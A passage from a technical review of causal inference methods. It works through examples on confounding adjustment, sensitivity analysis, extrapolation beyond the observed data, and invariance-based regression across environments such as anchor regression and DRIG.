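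Adjustment worked for the general outcome. Only 4.5 percent of users had opted in, so many devices had a very low propensity score, and trimming removed 32 percent of the sample. After trimming, the 95 percent intervals of all five estimators contained the experimental result, while without it only the doubly robust estimator's interval did.

A doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions of an outcome model and corrects them with a weighted average of the model's errors. If the outcome model is right, the errors average to zero and the correction does nothing. If the outcome model is wrong but the propensity scores are right, the correction removes the bias. With enough data, only one of the two models needs to be correct, provided the inputs include every confounder.

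Young and Dillon also varied the machine-learning models inside this estimator. Models that predicted better on held-out data generally gave estimates closer to the benchmark, and the worst ones did no better than the unadjusted difference. Held-out accuracy is a useful guide here because the analyst uses it only to choose how to model a fixed set of inputs.

Every method failed for the specific outcome. The best estimate was a 54 percent fall, but the experiment showed a 43 percent fall, a relative bias of about +0.26. The devices, feature, inputs and trimming were the same as before, so weak overlap is an unlikely explanation. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder that matters only for this outcome. The measured inputs barely predicted the outcome among devices with the feature.

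The biased estimates still ranked groups of devices correctly. In the experiment, the average effect ranged from −0.46 in the most affected group to −0.23 in the least affected. The observational estimates for the same groups ranged from −0.56 to −0.41. They could have helped someone choose where to enable the feature first, but would have misled someone deciding whether it was worth enabling.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

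Sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. In a linear model with a hidden confounder U, the bias is

(effect of U on Y) × (effect of U on X) × (variance of U) / (variance of X),

where both variances are what remains after accounting for the measured inputs. Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, use this formula as their starting point. It is a version of the earlier bias formula and gives the same 2.7 in the confounded example when H is unmeasured.

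The analyst does not know these effects, so it helps to express them as shares of variance. Suppose U explains a share r of the remaining variance in X, and the same share of the variance in Y that X and the measured inputs leave unexplained. The size of the bias is then

r/√(1 − r) × (residual standard deviation of Y) / (residual standard deviation of X).

The robustness value is the r at which this bias reaches a size the analyst considers important, usually the size of the estimate itself. A hidden confounder that explains less than this share of both variables cannot reduce the estimate to zero. In the example, the two standard deviations are 1.05 and 1, so a bias of 1.7 requires r = 0.77.

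The estimate has the wrong sign despite its high robustness value of 0.77. The guarantee doesn't apply because H explains 90 percent of the variance in X and 73 percent of the remaining variance in Y. The robustness value measures how strong a confounder must be to overturn a result, but judging whether such a confounder exists requires knowledge of the system. It is plausible that a single regulator largely controls another gene.

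Huang and McCartan extend the robustness value to compare methods. They use "relative bias" to mean the bias of one method compared with another, not the error measure defined earlier. Their example is a study of whether secret-police surveillance reduced individual protest in communist Poland. The original researchers mainly relied on an instrumental variable, one that affects surveillance but is otherwise unrelated to protest. Their instrument was the number of local priests who secretly worked with the police.

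| Method | Estimated effect | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with measured controls | −0.296 | 0.331 |
| Instrumental variable | −0.805 | 0.017 |
| Proxies for the hidden confounder | −0.627 | 0.011 |

The effects are in standard deviations. In the ordinary regression, a hidden confounder would have to explain about a third of the remaining variance in both surveillance and protest to remove the estimated effect. Population size, the strongest measured control, reached only 4.5%. In the instrumental-variable regression, violations of about 0.017 in the instrument's assumptions could be enough to remove the effect. Leaving out a confounder like one of the measured controls would produce violations of about 0.09.

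This does not make the regression estimate the most accurate of the three. Each value measures violations of different assumptions, and Huang and McCartan caution that the actual violations are unknown and that comparisons with measured controls cannot rule out a stronger hidden confounder. Still, the example shows that replacing a doubtful assumption with a more sophisticated method can make an estimate less robust to violated assumptions.

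The Windows data allow a rare check of robustness values against the truth, and the values were misleading. Young and Dillon used a related version that makes an extra assumption about how closely the confounder's two effects go together. It was 1.3 percent for the general outcome, where the estimate was correct, and about 75 percent for the specific outcome, where the estimate was biased. The general effect was tiny, 0.021 on a scale with a standard deviation of 6.7, so even a weak confounder could have reduced it to zero. The specific effect was so large that no plausible confounder could have done so, but one could still have greatly inflated the estimate.

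An analyst who cares about the size of an effect should therefore choose a threshold other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the treatment. *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (2021) estimates a gain of $1,165 from the job-training data with CPS controls, and finds that a hidden confounder resembling the measured ones could overturn even the conclusion that the gain is above zero.

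### What the data can check

Overlap is the easiest condition to examine. The analyst can plot the propensity scores of treated and control units if the treatment is yes-or-no, or compute the non-overlap ratio and the effective sample size if the input is continuous. These checks all rely on estimated probabilities, and Johansson and colleagues note that overlap becomes harder to achieve and to verify as the number of inputs grows. Adding inputs to make unconfoundedness more believable therefore tends to make overlap worse.

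Held-out data can test the outcome model in regions with observations. The analyst should measure the error separately for treated and control units, or at different values of X, since a good overall score can hide a poor fit in the smaller group.

Placebo tests can expose confounding but cannot prove its absence. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery winners that passed such tests. The study had six years of earlier earnings, which could serve both as controls and as placebo outcomes. When gene expression is measured only once, there is no earlier outcome to use. An analyst could instead use a gene that X is known not to affect as the placebo outcome. If the adjusted regression still finds an effect of X on that gene, the adjustment has missed some confounding.

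Different tests can also give different results. *A joint test of unconfoundedness and common trends* (2024) does not reject its assumptions on LaLonde's data, although Imbens and Xu's placebo tests failed. A test may fail to reject because the assumptions hold or because the sample is too small to show that they don't.

Unconfoundedness itself remains untestable, even when a regression with the right controls gives the right answer. In the confounded example with H measured, choose any number s and let

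X := H + U, Y := sX + (2 − s)H − (1 + s)U + N,

where U is now a second hidden cause of both genes. Every choice of s produces exactly the same data on X, Y and H as the original system. The regression on X and H gives −1 each time, but the causal slope is s. Only at s = −1 does U drop out of the equation for Y, leaving no confounding once the analyst adjusts for H.

An analyst can justify s = −1 only by knowing how X gets its value. Imbens and Xu consider unconfoundedness most credible when the factors that determine a treatment are well understood and measured, as when a doctor follows a written rule based on recorded test results. But in an unaltered cell, many regulators set a gene's expression, and an analyst can rarely identify and measure them all.

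## Assumptions that allow prediction beyond the training data

Adjustment can remove confounding only at input values that occur in the data. Many functions fit the data equally well but give different predictions at other values, so every prediction there depends on an assumption that connects those values to the observed ones.

### Curves that the observed range determines

Suppose the causal function belongs to a class in which any two functions that agree on the support of the training inputs agree everywhere. If the data determine the causal function on that support, they also determine a function that minimizes the worst-case risk, however far the interventions move the inputs. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for interventions that shift the inputs and for any set of interventions that includes at least one that removes confounding.

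In the earlier example of a curve that levels off, f(x) = 10x²/(x² + 4), the control cells have x values from 4 to 6. An analyst who knows that the curve has the form Vx²/(x² + k) can use its values of 8 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6 to find that V = 10 and k = 4. The formula then gives the correct f(x) at every x.

But the exponent has to be right. The formula 12x/(x + 2) passes through the same two points and stays within about 0.05 of the true curve between them, but at x = 1 it gives 4 when the true value is 2. Both formulas correctly give 0 for a knockout, but only because all formulas of these two kinds are zero at x = 0, whatever the data. If the outcome gene were expressed even without X, both would be wrong.

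Linear continuation requires less knowledge of the function. The function can have any smooth shape inside the support, as long as it continues along its tangent at the edge once outside. The curve has a slope of 0.8 at x = 4, so linear continuation predicts 7.2 at x = 3, where the true value is 6.9. At x = 0 it predicts 4.8, as the ReLU network did earlier, but the true value is 0.

### Adding an instrument

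Continuing a confounded regression along its tangent would extend the bias beyond the training data. Christiansen and colleagues therefore combine linear continuation with an instrumental variable, which affects X but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. They call the method NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator).

The earlier confounded example, with a fitted slope of 1.7 and a causal slope of −1, contains a possible instrument. This is U, the part of X that does not come from the hidden regulator H. Using U as a control made the slope worse, but it works well as an instrument. For any candidate slope b, the prediction error is

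Y − bX = (2 − b)H − (1 + b)U + N,

which is uncorrelated with U only if b = −1.

NILE minimises the squared error plus two penalties. The first is λ times the part of the squared error that the instrument can predict, and the second discourages sharply curved functions. Without the second penalty, the slope in the example is (1.7 − 0.1λ)/(1 + 0.1λ). It falls from 1.7 at λ = 0 to 0.35 at λ = 10 and −0.75 at λ = 100, and it approaches −1 as λ grows. The method picks the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer finds a relation between the errors and the instrument.

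Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE on simulated datasets of 200 observations. A standard nonparametric instrumental-variable method did slightly better inside the observed range, but NILE did better under strong interventions. The simulated functions all satisfied NILE's assumption of linearity outside the central part of the data, so the test doesn't measure how often that assumption holds.

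If the instrument has no effect on X, the errors cannot depend on it, and NILE reduces to ordinary regression. Christiansen and colleagues point out that NILE therefore avoids the high variance that most instrumental-variable methods have with weak instruments. But all of the confounding bias remains, and the output looks the same as when the instrument works.

An analyst may want to predict what happens when someone changes the instrument itself, such as the dose of a drug that lowers X. If the new dose lies outside the tested range, knowing the effect of X on Y isn't enough. Christiansen and colleagues prove that even when this effect is linear, the data cannot support a reliable prediction unless the analyst also makes an assumption that restricts how X depends on the dose.

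### Noise that enters before the curve

Most regression models add the noise after the function, as in Y = f(X) + noise. *Engression*, a method developed by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, can use a different structure:

Y = f(X + η),

where the noise η is independent of X. For example, X might be a gene's RNA level, while the outcome responds to the level of its protein, which varies around the RNA level. A cell with X = 4 and η = −1 then shows the value of the curve at 3, although no cell has X = 3.

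Suppose f is the curve that levels off, and η lies between −1 and 1 with a median of 0. The analyst can extend the curve in four steps:

1. Among cells with x = 5, the lowest outcome is 8.
2. Among cells with x = 4, the median outcome is also 8. Because f is increasing and the median of η is 0, this is f(4).
3. The lowest outcome at x = 5 is therefore f(4), so the lowest value of η is −1.
4. The noise doesn't depend on X, so the lowest outcome at x = 4, which is 6.9, must be f(3).

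The same reasoning applies at the upper end, so the data determine the curve from 3 to 7. They contain no information about x = 0, because no cell's noise is large enough to reach it. Even at x = 3, they determine only the median outcome, f(3). The mean also depends on the curve between 2 and 3, because some cells have negative η.

*Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (Yang, Tarp and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a method called frengression. If f is strictly monotone, the method recovers the median outcome under intervention as far beyond the observed range as the noise extends. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so in theory the method recovers the whole curve. In practice, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, predicting a knockout would require cells at x = 4 with η near −4, and such cells are extremely rare.

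Both methods have to learn the whole distribution of outcomes at each x, because f(3) can't be worked out from the mean alone. They minimise a loss equal to the average distance between generated and observed outcomes, minus half the average distance between two generated outcomes. If the outcomes at some x are 4 and 8, equally often, a model that always generates 6 has a loss of 2. A model that generates 4 and 8 equally often has the correct spread and a lower loss of 2 − 1 = 1.

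Frengression also handles confounding if every confounder is measured. It models the outcome under do(X = x) as a function of x and independent noise η, and separately models how η depends on X and the confounders in the observational data. In the confounded example with H measured, the outcome under intervention is −x + 2.9η, and control cells with H = 1 have an average η of about 1. To predict the outcome of an intervention, the method draws η without regard to X.

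If the noise enters before the curve, the outcomes should vary more where the curve is steeper, so an analyst can partly check this assumption. In the example, the outcomes span 1.7 units at x = 4 and 0.6 at x = 6. But noise that enters after the curve and shrinks as x rises could produce the same pattern, and an analyst using the method would then mistake it for information about the curve. Yang and colleagues report accurate estimates beyond the observed treatment values in their experiments.

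### Intervals from the slopes in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. In the simplest version, its slope outside must lie between the lowest and highest slopes inside. This gives an interval of possible values for the function at each point outside the support. With several inputs, the condition applies to the slope in every direction.

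Between x = 4 and x = 6, the slope of the levelling-off curve ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. If the slope stays in that range below 4, moving from x = 4 to x = 0 lowers the outcome by between 1.2 and 3.2, which gives an interval from 4.8 to 6.8. This is narrower than the earlier interval of 4.8 to 11.2, which used only a limit on the size of the slope, but it still excludes the true value of 0 because the curve is much steeper below 4. Limiting the curvature instead of the slope gives an interval from 1.3 to 3.8, which also excludes the true value.

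The assumption works better when the data include the most extreme part of the curve. If the control cells ranged from 1 to 6, the data would include the steepest point, near x = 1.15, and the interval for a knockout would run from −1.2 to 1.7, which contains the true value.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the interval has the lowest worst-case squared error under their assumption. They also divide the interval's width by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score. A score above 1 means the uncertainty from extrapolation exceeds the noise. In the example with data from 4 to 6 and a noise variance of 1, the score of 2 is a good reason for caution, even though the interval is wrong.

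Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method on two real datasets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from body measurements. When they held out whole ranges of crown area or length, standard 80 percent prediction intervals sometimes contained far fewer than 80 percent of the outcomes. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. These results are good evidence for the assumption in those ranges, although Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check it beyond the data.

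The method can also bound a causal dose-response curve outside the observed doses, provided that the analyst has already dealt with confounding inside them.

### Predicting stronger actions through what they change

An experimenter may have tried an action only at low strength and want to know what a stronger one would do. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study this problem when the action A changes an intermediate state Z, which in turn affects the outcome:

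Z := MA + V, Y := ℓ(Z) + U.

M is a matrix of slopes, and ℓ can be nonlinear. The noise terms V and U may be correlated, so hidden causes may affect both the state and the outcome, but A must be independent of V and U.

Take Z := A + V and Y := Z² + U, where V has variance 1 and the experimenter has tried actions between −1 and 1. The average outcome is A² + 1, but a regression of Y on A cannot establish that this formula continues to A = 3. The state covers a much wider range than the action, because V adds to it. An analyst who observes Z can therefore proceed as follows:

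1. Regress Z on A to find the slope of 1, and calculate V for each unit as the part of Z that A does not explain.
2. Regress Y on a function of Z plus a function of V. The second function absorbs the confounding, which leaves Z² as the effect of the state.
3. Average (3 + V)² over all units, which gives 9 + 1 = 10.

Often Z is hidden and the analyst sees only complicated measurements that depend on it, such as the pixels of an image. In that case, Saengkyongam and colleagues train a neural network to compress the measurements into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them. They add a penalty that makes the average of these numbers depend linearly on A. Under further conditions, including measurements without noise, the numbers equal Z apart from a linear change of scale and a shift. The later regression compensates for both, so the three steps still work.

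In simulations, the researchers trained their method on actions between −1 and 1 and used it to predict the effects of actions between −3 and −1. It had much lower errors than a neural network that predicted Y from A alone, and did nearly as well as a version that used the true Z. All of this evidence comes from synthetic data that met the method's assumptions.

The action's effect on the state must stay linear at untested strengths. If Z stopped responding once A reached 2, the true average at A = 3 would be 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 10. Drugs often saturate this way, and data from low doses may not show it. The method also needs wide variation in V, because the analyst has to learn ℓ at the values that the stronger action will produce.

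### Combining experiments on single variables

Ten genes can be knocked down in 1,023 different combinations, but only ten of these involve a single gene. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, show that observational data and single-variable interventions are enough to predict the effects of joint interventions if each variable, together with its own hidden confounder, adds a separate contribution to the outcome.

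With two genes, the confounding changes a gene's contribution only when nobody sets that gene. Setting gene 1 therefore gives its causal contribution plus the confounded contribution of gene 2, and setting gene 2 gives the reverse. Adding these averages and subtracting the observational one cancels both confounded parts:

joint average = average with gene 1 set + average with gene 2 set − observational average.

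All the averages must refer to cells with the same values of both genes. If the averages are 9, 10 and 12, the predicted joint average is 7.

Kekić and colleagues also give an example in which this fails without additivity. A hidden factor C switches gene 1 on whenever it is present, and gene 2 can be on only if gene 1 is. In one system the outcome requires both genes and C, and in the other it requires only gene 2 and C. Switching off gene 1 alone also switches off gene 2, so no single intervention can distinguish the systems. An experimenter must switch gene 1 off while keeping gene 2 on. If C and the outcome's other random requirement each occur half the time, this joint intervention produces the outcome in 0 percent of cells in the first system and 25 percent in the second.

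In simulations with five variables, the method predicted joint effects almost as accurately as a model trained on joint experiments, but it needed more than ten times as much data.

The proof that relies on additivity still requires the same combinations of values to be possible in the observational data and under every intervention, so it doesn't cover inputs outside the observational range. A strong knockdown often violates this condition. Additivity can also fail, as it did for some gene pairs in the K562 experiments. Kekić and colleagues cite ecological research in which several environmental threats together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so additive models underestimated the risk of extinction.

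If the analyst suspects that certain variables interact, the method can treat them as a group. It then needs a joint experiment on each group, but assumes additivity only between groups.

### Learning interactions from noise

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict interactions from data in which only one input is active at a time. Their method, DExtrI, extends an additive model with interaction terms that have noise inside the nonlinear function, as in engression.

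Suppose two drugs at doses x₁ and x₂ produce the outcome

Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε),

where ε is standard normal noise. With drug 2 alone at dose 1, the outcomes are distributed as they would be without any drug if ε were 1 higher in every sample. Adding a dose of drug 2 is therefore equivalent to raising the noise by 1. The analyst can already see what drug 1 does in samples where the noise happens to be high. The median outcome with both drugs at dose 1 should equal the outcome of drug 1 alone when ε = 1, which is its 84th percentile, or 7.4. Adding the separate effects on the median would give only 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4.

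Predicting the effect of a drug combination from single-drug data this way works only if the drugs combine with each other in the same way as each combines with the noise. The interaction part must also rise or fall steadily with the noise. If measurement noise grew with the outcome, the single-drug data could look as though the drugs interacted even when their effects were additive. RNA counts usually vary more at higher expression levels, so this is a real risk in gene-expression data.

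Šola and colleagues report that DExtrI successfully predicted unseen combinations on synthetic and real data, including drug-combination screens. Its predictions apply only to new combinations in which each dose lies within the tested range. They also note that their neural networks do not enforce all of the theory's conditions, and that a wrong number of interaction terms is hard to detect from data on single inputs.

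### A mechanism for patients without comparable data

A model of the underlying physical process can also connect observed and unobserved cases. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) applies this idea to digital twins, which simulate how an individual patient would respond to different treatments. Its example is patients who have taken a GLP-1 drug for six months to treat obesity and might continue, stop or switch to another drug.

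Patients who have lost a lot of weight without side effects almost never stop treatment at that point. The data therefore contain hardly any information about how stopping would affect them, but a digital twin still predicts the outcome. Cao splits the average outcome into a part for patient types that sometimes stop and a part for those that never do.

For the first group, Cao uses the twin's predictions as the outcome model in the doubly robust correction described in the previous section. The correction depends on the same conditions as before. In a simulation, estimates from four twins differed by up to 0.66 percentage points of weight loss before the correction and by up to 0.03 points after it.

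For the second group there are no outcomes with which to correct the twins, so the prediction depends on an equation for energy balance:

rate of weight change = −[P·u + (β + k(u))·x] / ρ.

Here x is the change in weight since treatment began, u is the drug exposure, and P is the reduction in food intake that the drug causes. The parameter β describes how energy use changes with weight, k(u) describes how strongly appetite rises as weight falls, and ρ is the energy stored per unit of weight. Data from patients who continue treatment help determine P and the appetite response on the drug. Weight records from before treatment and data from similar patients who stopped treatment help determine the appetite response off the drug.

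The equation alone predicts that weight eventually returns to its starting level after the drug is stopped. A meta-regression of six trials, which Cao cites, instead estimated that regain levels off at about three quarters of the weight lost. Cao therefore allows the true rate of change to differ from the equation by a limited amount and reports the range of all outcomes compatible with that limit and the data.

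For example, suppose a patient has lost 10 percent of their weight, and the mechanism predicts that they will regain 60 percent of this loss within a year of stopping, leaving them 4 percent below their starting weight. If the regain slows exponentially, an unexplained drift of up to 0.1 percentage points a month in either direction widens this prediction to 3.2 to 4.8 percent. A drift of up to 0.5 points a month widens it to 0.1 to 7.9 percent.

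Doctors may later begin to stop treatment in patient types that previously always continued. Comparing the earlier predictions with these patients' outcomes can show that the allowed departure from the equation was too small, but it cannot set an upper limit on the departure for patients who still never stop. In the simulation, this test rejected the exact equation every time, and the ranges contained the truth for every departure that the test did not reject. Extrapolating without the mechanism gave a bias of 0.5 points. The simulation used published physiology and trial results, so it shows that the approach can work but does not test the equation on real patients.

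### What the data can check

| Assumption | What an analyst can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linear continuation with an instrument | The fit inside the range and whether the instrument affects X | The function is linear outside, and the instrument affects Y only through X |
| Noise before the curve | Whether outcomes vary more where the curve is steeper | No other source of noise explains the pattern |
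| Slopes no more extreme outside | Coverage on held-out ranges | The same limits hold beyond all the data |
| Linear effect of an action on a state | Linearity at the strengths already tried | Linearity at greater strengths |
| Additive joint effects | The fit to observational and single-intervention data | The variables do not interact when someone sets them together |
| Interactions that work like the noise | The fit to the outcome distributions for single inputs | The inputs combine with each other as they do with the noise |
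| A mechanism with limited error | Whether past outcomes require a larger error | The error is no larger for patients without comparable data |

Holding out the edge of the observed range is a useful test, but it can miss large errors further away. Suppose an analyst fits the levelling-off curve only between 4.5 and 6 and uses linear continuation to predict a value of 8.04 at x = 4, where the true value is 8.00. With a noise variance of 1, the analyst would need about 2,500 cells near x = 4 to detect this difference. Yet linear continuation from the full observed range to x = 0 is off by 4.8.

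A few cells from a partial knockdown would be much more informative. At x = 2, the true average is 5, while the formula with the wrong exponent predicts 6 and linear continuation predicts 6.4. With 16 cells at this value, the standard error would be 0.25, small enough to reject both predictions.

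## Using several environments to make regressions hold up under interventions

Cells from a partial knockdown can be used to train a model as well as to test it. With these cells in the training data, an analyst can see which relations between genes change under intervention and which stay the same. A relation that has stayed the same in every environment so far is a better candidate for prediction in a new one. Several methods build on this idea, differing in what has to stay the same and in how strong the new intervention may be.

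### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs. It keeps a subset if the distribution of the outcome given those inputs is the same in all training environments, and it returns the inputs that all the kept subsets share. If there is no hidden confounding and no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome from its causes, the set of direct causes passes the test, so every input the method returns is a direct cause.

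In the earlier example, X₁ drives the outcome Y, and Y drives X₂. Suppose a second environment adds variation with variance 1 to X₁. The distribution of Y changes, so the empty subset fails. The slope of Y on X₂ alone moves from 0.91 to 0.95, so that subset also fails, given enough data. X₁ alone passes, and so does the pair. These two subsets share only X₁, so the method correctly returns X₁. If the second environment instead adds variation only to X₂, the distribution of Y doesn't change, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no variables.

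Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that the method often returns nothing in practice, either because the environments are too similar or because the outcome is confounded. The second problem occurs in the confounded example, where the causal slope is −1 and the fitted slope is 1.7. Adding variation with variance 1 to X lowers the fitted slope to 0.35 and raises the variance of Y from 4 to 5, so neither X nor the empty subset passes. When Kostin and colleagues used RPE1 control cells and three knockdown environments, no subset of the nine input genes passed.

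### Causal Dantzig

The causal Dantzig can handle hidden confounding because it requires less to stay the same. It assumes that the covariance between each input and ξ, everything else that affects Y, is equal in all environments. In the confounded example this covariance is 2.7. The covariance of X and Y is therefore −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 in control cells, where X has variance 1, and −2 + 2.7 = 0.7 in the second environment, where X has variance 2. Subtracting one from the other removes the 2.7, and dividing by the difference in variance gives the causal slope:

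(0.7 − 1.7) / (2 − 1) = −1.

With several inputs, the environments must differ in every direction of the input space, or the equations have no unique solution. The differences must also be large. In this example, with 1,000 cells in each environment, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2. If the second environment added a variance of only 0.05, this difference would be smaller than its standard error, and the estimated slope could take almost any value.

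The assumption fails if an intervention acts on a hidden cause. Suppose the second environment raises the variance of the hidden regulator H by 1 and leaves X's own noise unchanged. The variance of X then rises by 1 and its covariance with Y rises by 2, so the method returns a slope of 2. Knockdowns of unmeasured genes could easily have this effect.

An intervention on the outcome causes a similar problem. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, simulate an environment that shifts two inputs and the outcome together. The causal slopes are 1 and 0, but the calculation gives 0.44 and −0.92. The second input is an effect of the outcome, so it carries information about the outcome's shift. The calculated slopes may give stable predictions, but they don't measure causal effects.

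### Anchor regression and DRIG

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the analyst choose a point between ordinary regression and full invariance. It needs an anchor A, a variable from outside the system such as a label for the environment. For any list of slopes β, let r = Y − Xβ be the prediction error. Split r into r_A, the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict, and the remainder r_⊥. Anchor regression minimises

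E[r_⊥²] + γ E[r_A²].

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that go along with the anchor.

Yang and colleagues set out exactly which shifts this protects against. Collect the inputs, the outcome and any hidden causes in a list W, and suppose they follow the linear equations W = BW + MA + ε. B holds their effects on one another and M holds the effects of the anchor. A new environment replaces MA with a shift δ that is independent of the noise ε and acts only in directions the anchor can produce. The slopes from anchor regression have the lowest worst-case risk over all such shifts with

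E[δδᵀ] ≤ γ E[(MA)(MA)ᵀ].

This matrix inequality means that, in every direction, the mean square of the shift is at most γ times the mean square of the shift that the anchor produced in the training data.

Suppose the confounded example has two training environments of equal size, one with X raised by 1 and the other with X lowered by 1. For a slope b, the worst-case risk is

1.11 + (b − 1.7)² + γ(b + 1)².

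The first two terms are the risk on control cells, and the third comes from the shift. The best slope is (1.7 − γ)/(1 + γ).

| Largest mean square of the shift, γ | Best slope | Its worst-case risk | Risk of fitted slope, 1.7 | Risk of causal slope, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 8.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 2.57 | 2.93 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 4.76 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| 4 | −0.46 | 6.94 | 30.27 | 8.40 |
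| 25 | −0.90 | 8.12 | 183.36 | 8.40 |

The best slope stays positive until γ reaches 1.7, so under moderate shifts the best predictor still has the direction of X's effect wrong.

DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients), the method of Shen and colleagues, works from the risks in the environments directly. Let R₀ be the risk on control cells, R_e the risk in environment e, and ω_e weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

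R₀ + γ Σ ω_e (R_e − R₀).

This is the risk on control cells at γ = 0 and the pooled risk at γ = 1. Its guarantee assumes linear equations W = BW + ε_e, with the same B everywhere and noise that may differ between environments. Write S_e for the matrix E[ε_e ε_eᵀ]. The objective equals the worst-case risk when a new environment replaces the noise with any δ that satisfies

E[δδᵀ] ≤ S₀ + γ Σ ω_e (S_e − S₀).

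DRIG can use changes in variance as well as in the mean. Suppose half the training cells are controls and the other half have extra variation in X with mean 0 and variance 1. The average error is then the same in both environments, so an anchor that only labels the environment explains none of the error, and anchor regression returns the pooled slope of 0.8 at every γ. DRIG gives 0.8 at γ = 1 but −0.75 at γ = 20.

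The guarantee also requires S₀ ≤ S_e, which means no intervention can reduce the mean square of the noise in any direction. A real knockdown may make a gene's expression less variable and may also weaken the effects of the gene's regulators, which changes B.

Causal regularization, the method of Berarducci and colleagues, drops the structural equations and needs no control environment. It takes two environments and minimises

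½(R₁ + R₂) + (γ/2)(β − β*)ᵀG(β − β*),

where β* is the causal Dantzig solution and G measures how much the inputs' second moments differ between the environments. G takes the absolute size of the difference in each principal direction, so it doesn't matter which environment varies more. The objective is the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a limit that grows with γ. As γ increases, the slopes move from pooled least squares to β*.

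Berarducci and colleagues compared causal regularization with anchor regression in a simulation where one environment shifted the outcome's cause and the other shifted its effect. Causal regularization approached the causal slopes, but anchor regression did not, however large γ became. An environment label with two values only requires the average errors in the two environments to be equal, and one equation can't determine two slopes. Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* that a single label can still be enough, but it must be a valid instrument and change the shape of each input's distribution, not just its mean, and the analyst must model the full distributions.

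### When the causal function is the safest predictor

In the table above, the causal slope never has the lowest worst-case risk. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if all the possible interventions act on the inputs and at least one removes the confounding. The causal function's risk is the same under every intervention on the inputs, 8.4 in the example. When someone randomises X, any other slope b has a risk of 8.4 + (b + 1)², so its worst case is higher.

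A non-causal function can do better than the causal function under small shifts. To show what happens when the analyst misjudges the shifts' strength, Christiansen and colleagues compare the causal function with one that is optimal for a given set of confounding-preserving interventions. The optimal function's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's on any smaller set, but it may be higher once an intervention falls outside the original set. In the example, an analyst who expects shifts with a mean square of at most 1 would choose the slope 0.35. If the mean square turns out to be 3, this slope and the causal slope have the same risk. If it is 25, the risk is 48.5 for the chosen slope and 8.4 for the causal slope.

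Real changes of setting are often milder than those the theory allows for. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used all the features with predictors restricted to causes, on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used domain knowledge to decide which features were causes. The predictors that used all the features were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one, and their accuracy did not fall by more when the domain changed.

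Kostin and colleagues, who cite this study, offer two explanations for such results. The training environments are usually not enough to identify which inputs are invariant, and a model restricted to invariant inputs may predict poorly in the setting that matters. A third possibility is that the change acts on the outcome or on a hidden cause, in which case the causal function has no guarantee. In the earlier knockdown of the hidden regulator, the causal function's risk was 44.4 and the ordinary regression's was 1.47.

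An analyst who expects modest changes therefore has little reason to drop useful predictors merely because they are not causes. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the worst case under strong interventions on the inputs.

### Environments made from a single dataset

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to look for invariance when there is only one training environment. They assume that the outcome follows Y := g₀(X) + ε, where ε is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X). The causal function's mean squared error must then be the same among cells with low predictions as among cells with high ones. The method checks any candidate function g for this property:

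1. Calculate g(X) and the squared error R for every cell.
2. Choose a threshold s and keep only the cells with predictions up to s. These cells form a synthetic environment.
3. Compare the error in this environment with the overall error R̄, using E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − R̄ · P(g(X) ≤ s). The indicator 1{…} is 1 for the cells kept and 0 for the others.
4. Square this difference and average it over thresholds drawn from the predictions themselves. The result is the penalty T(g).

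The method then minimises the ordinary risk plus λT(g). If a function has a mean squared error of 1 for the lower half of its predictions and 3 for the upper half, T is 1/12. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 8.3 to the function's risk of 2.

Many functions can pass the check, so identifying the causal one without real environments requires a further assumption. Yang and colleagues assume that the predictions of every function that passes are uncorrelated with ε. They call this condition orthogonality, and it cannot be tested using data from a single distribution.

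The condition fails when the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal and least squares differs from the causal function. In the example where X₁ drives Y and Y drives X₂, the least-squares slopes of 0.17 and 0.83 leave an error independent of both inputs. Least squares therefore passes the check exactly and has lower risk than the causal function, so the method selects it at every λ. Yang and colleagues used noise with two peaks in their linear simulations to avoid this case.

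The confounded example fails in another way. The causal function's mean squared error is 1.11 at X = 0 but 30.3 at X = 2, because X carries information about the hidden regulator. The check would reject the causal function and accept the fitted slope of 1.7. The method allows hidden confounding only if ε stays independent of the causal prediction.

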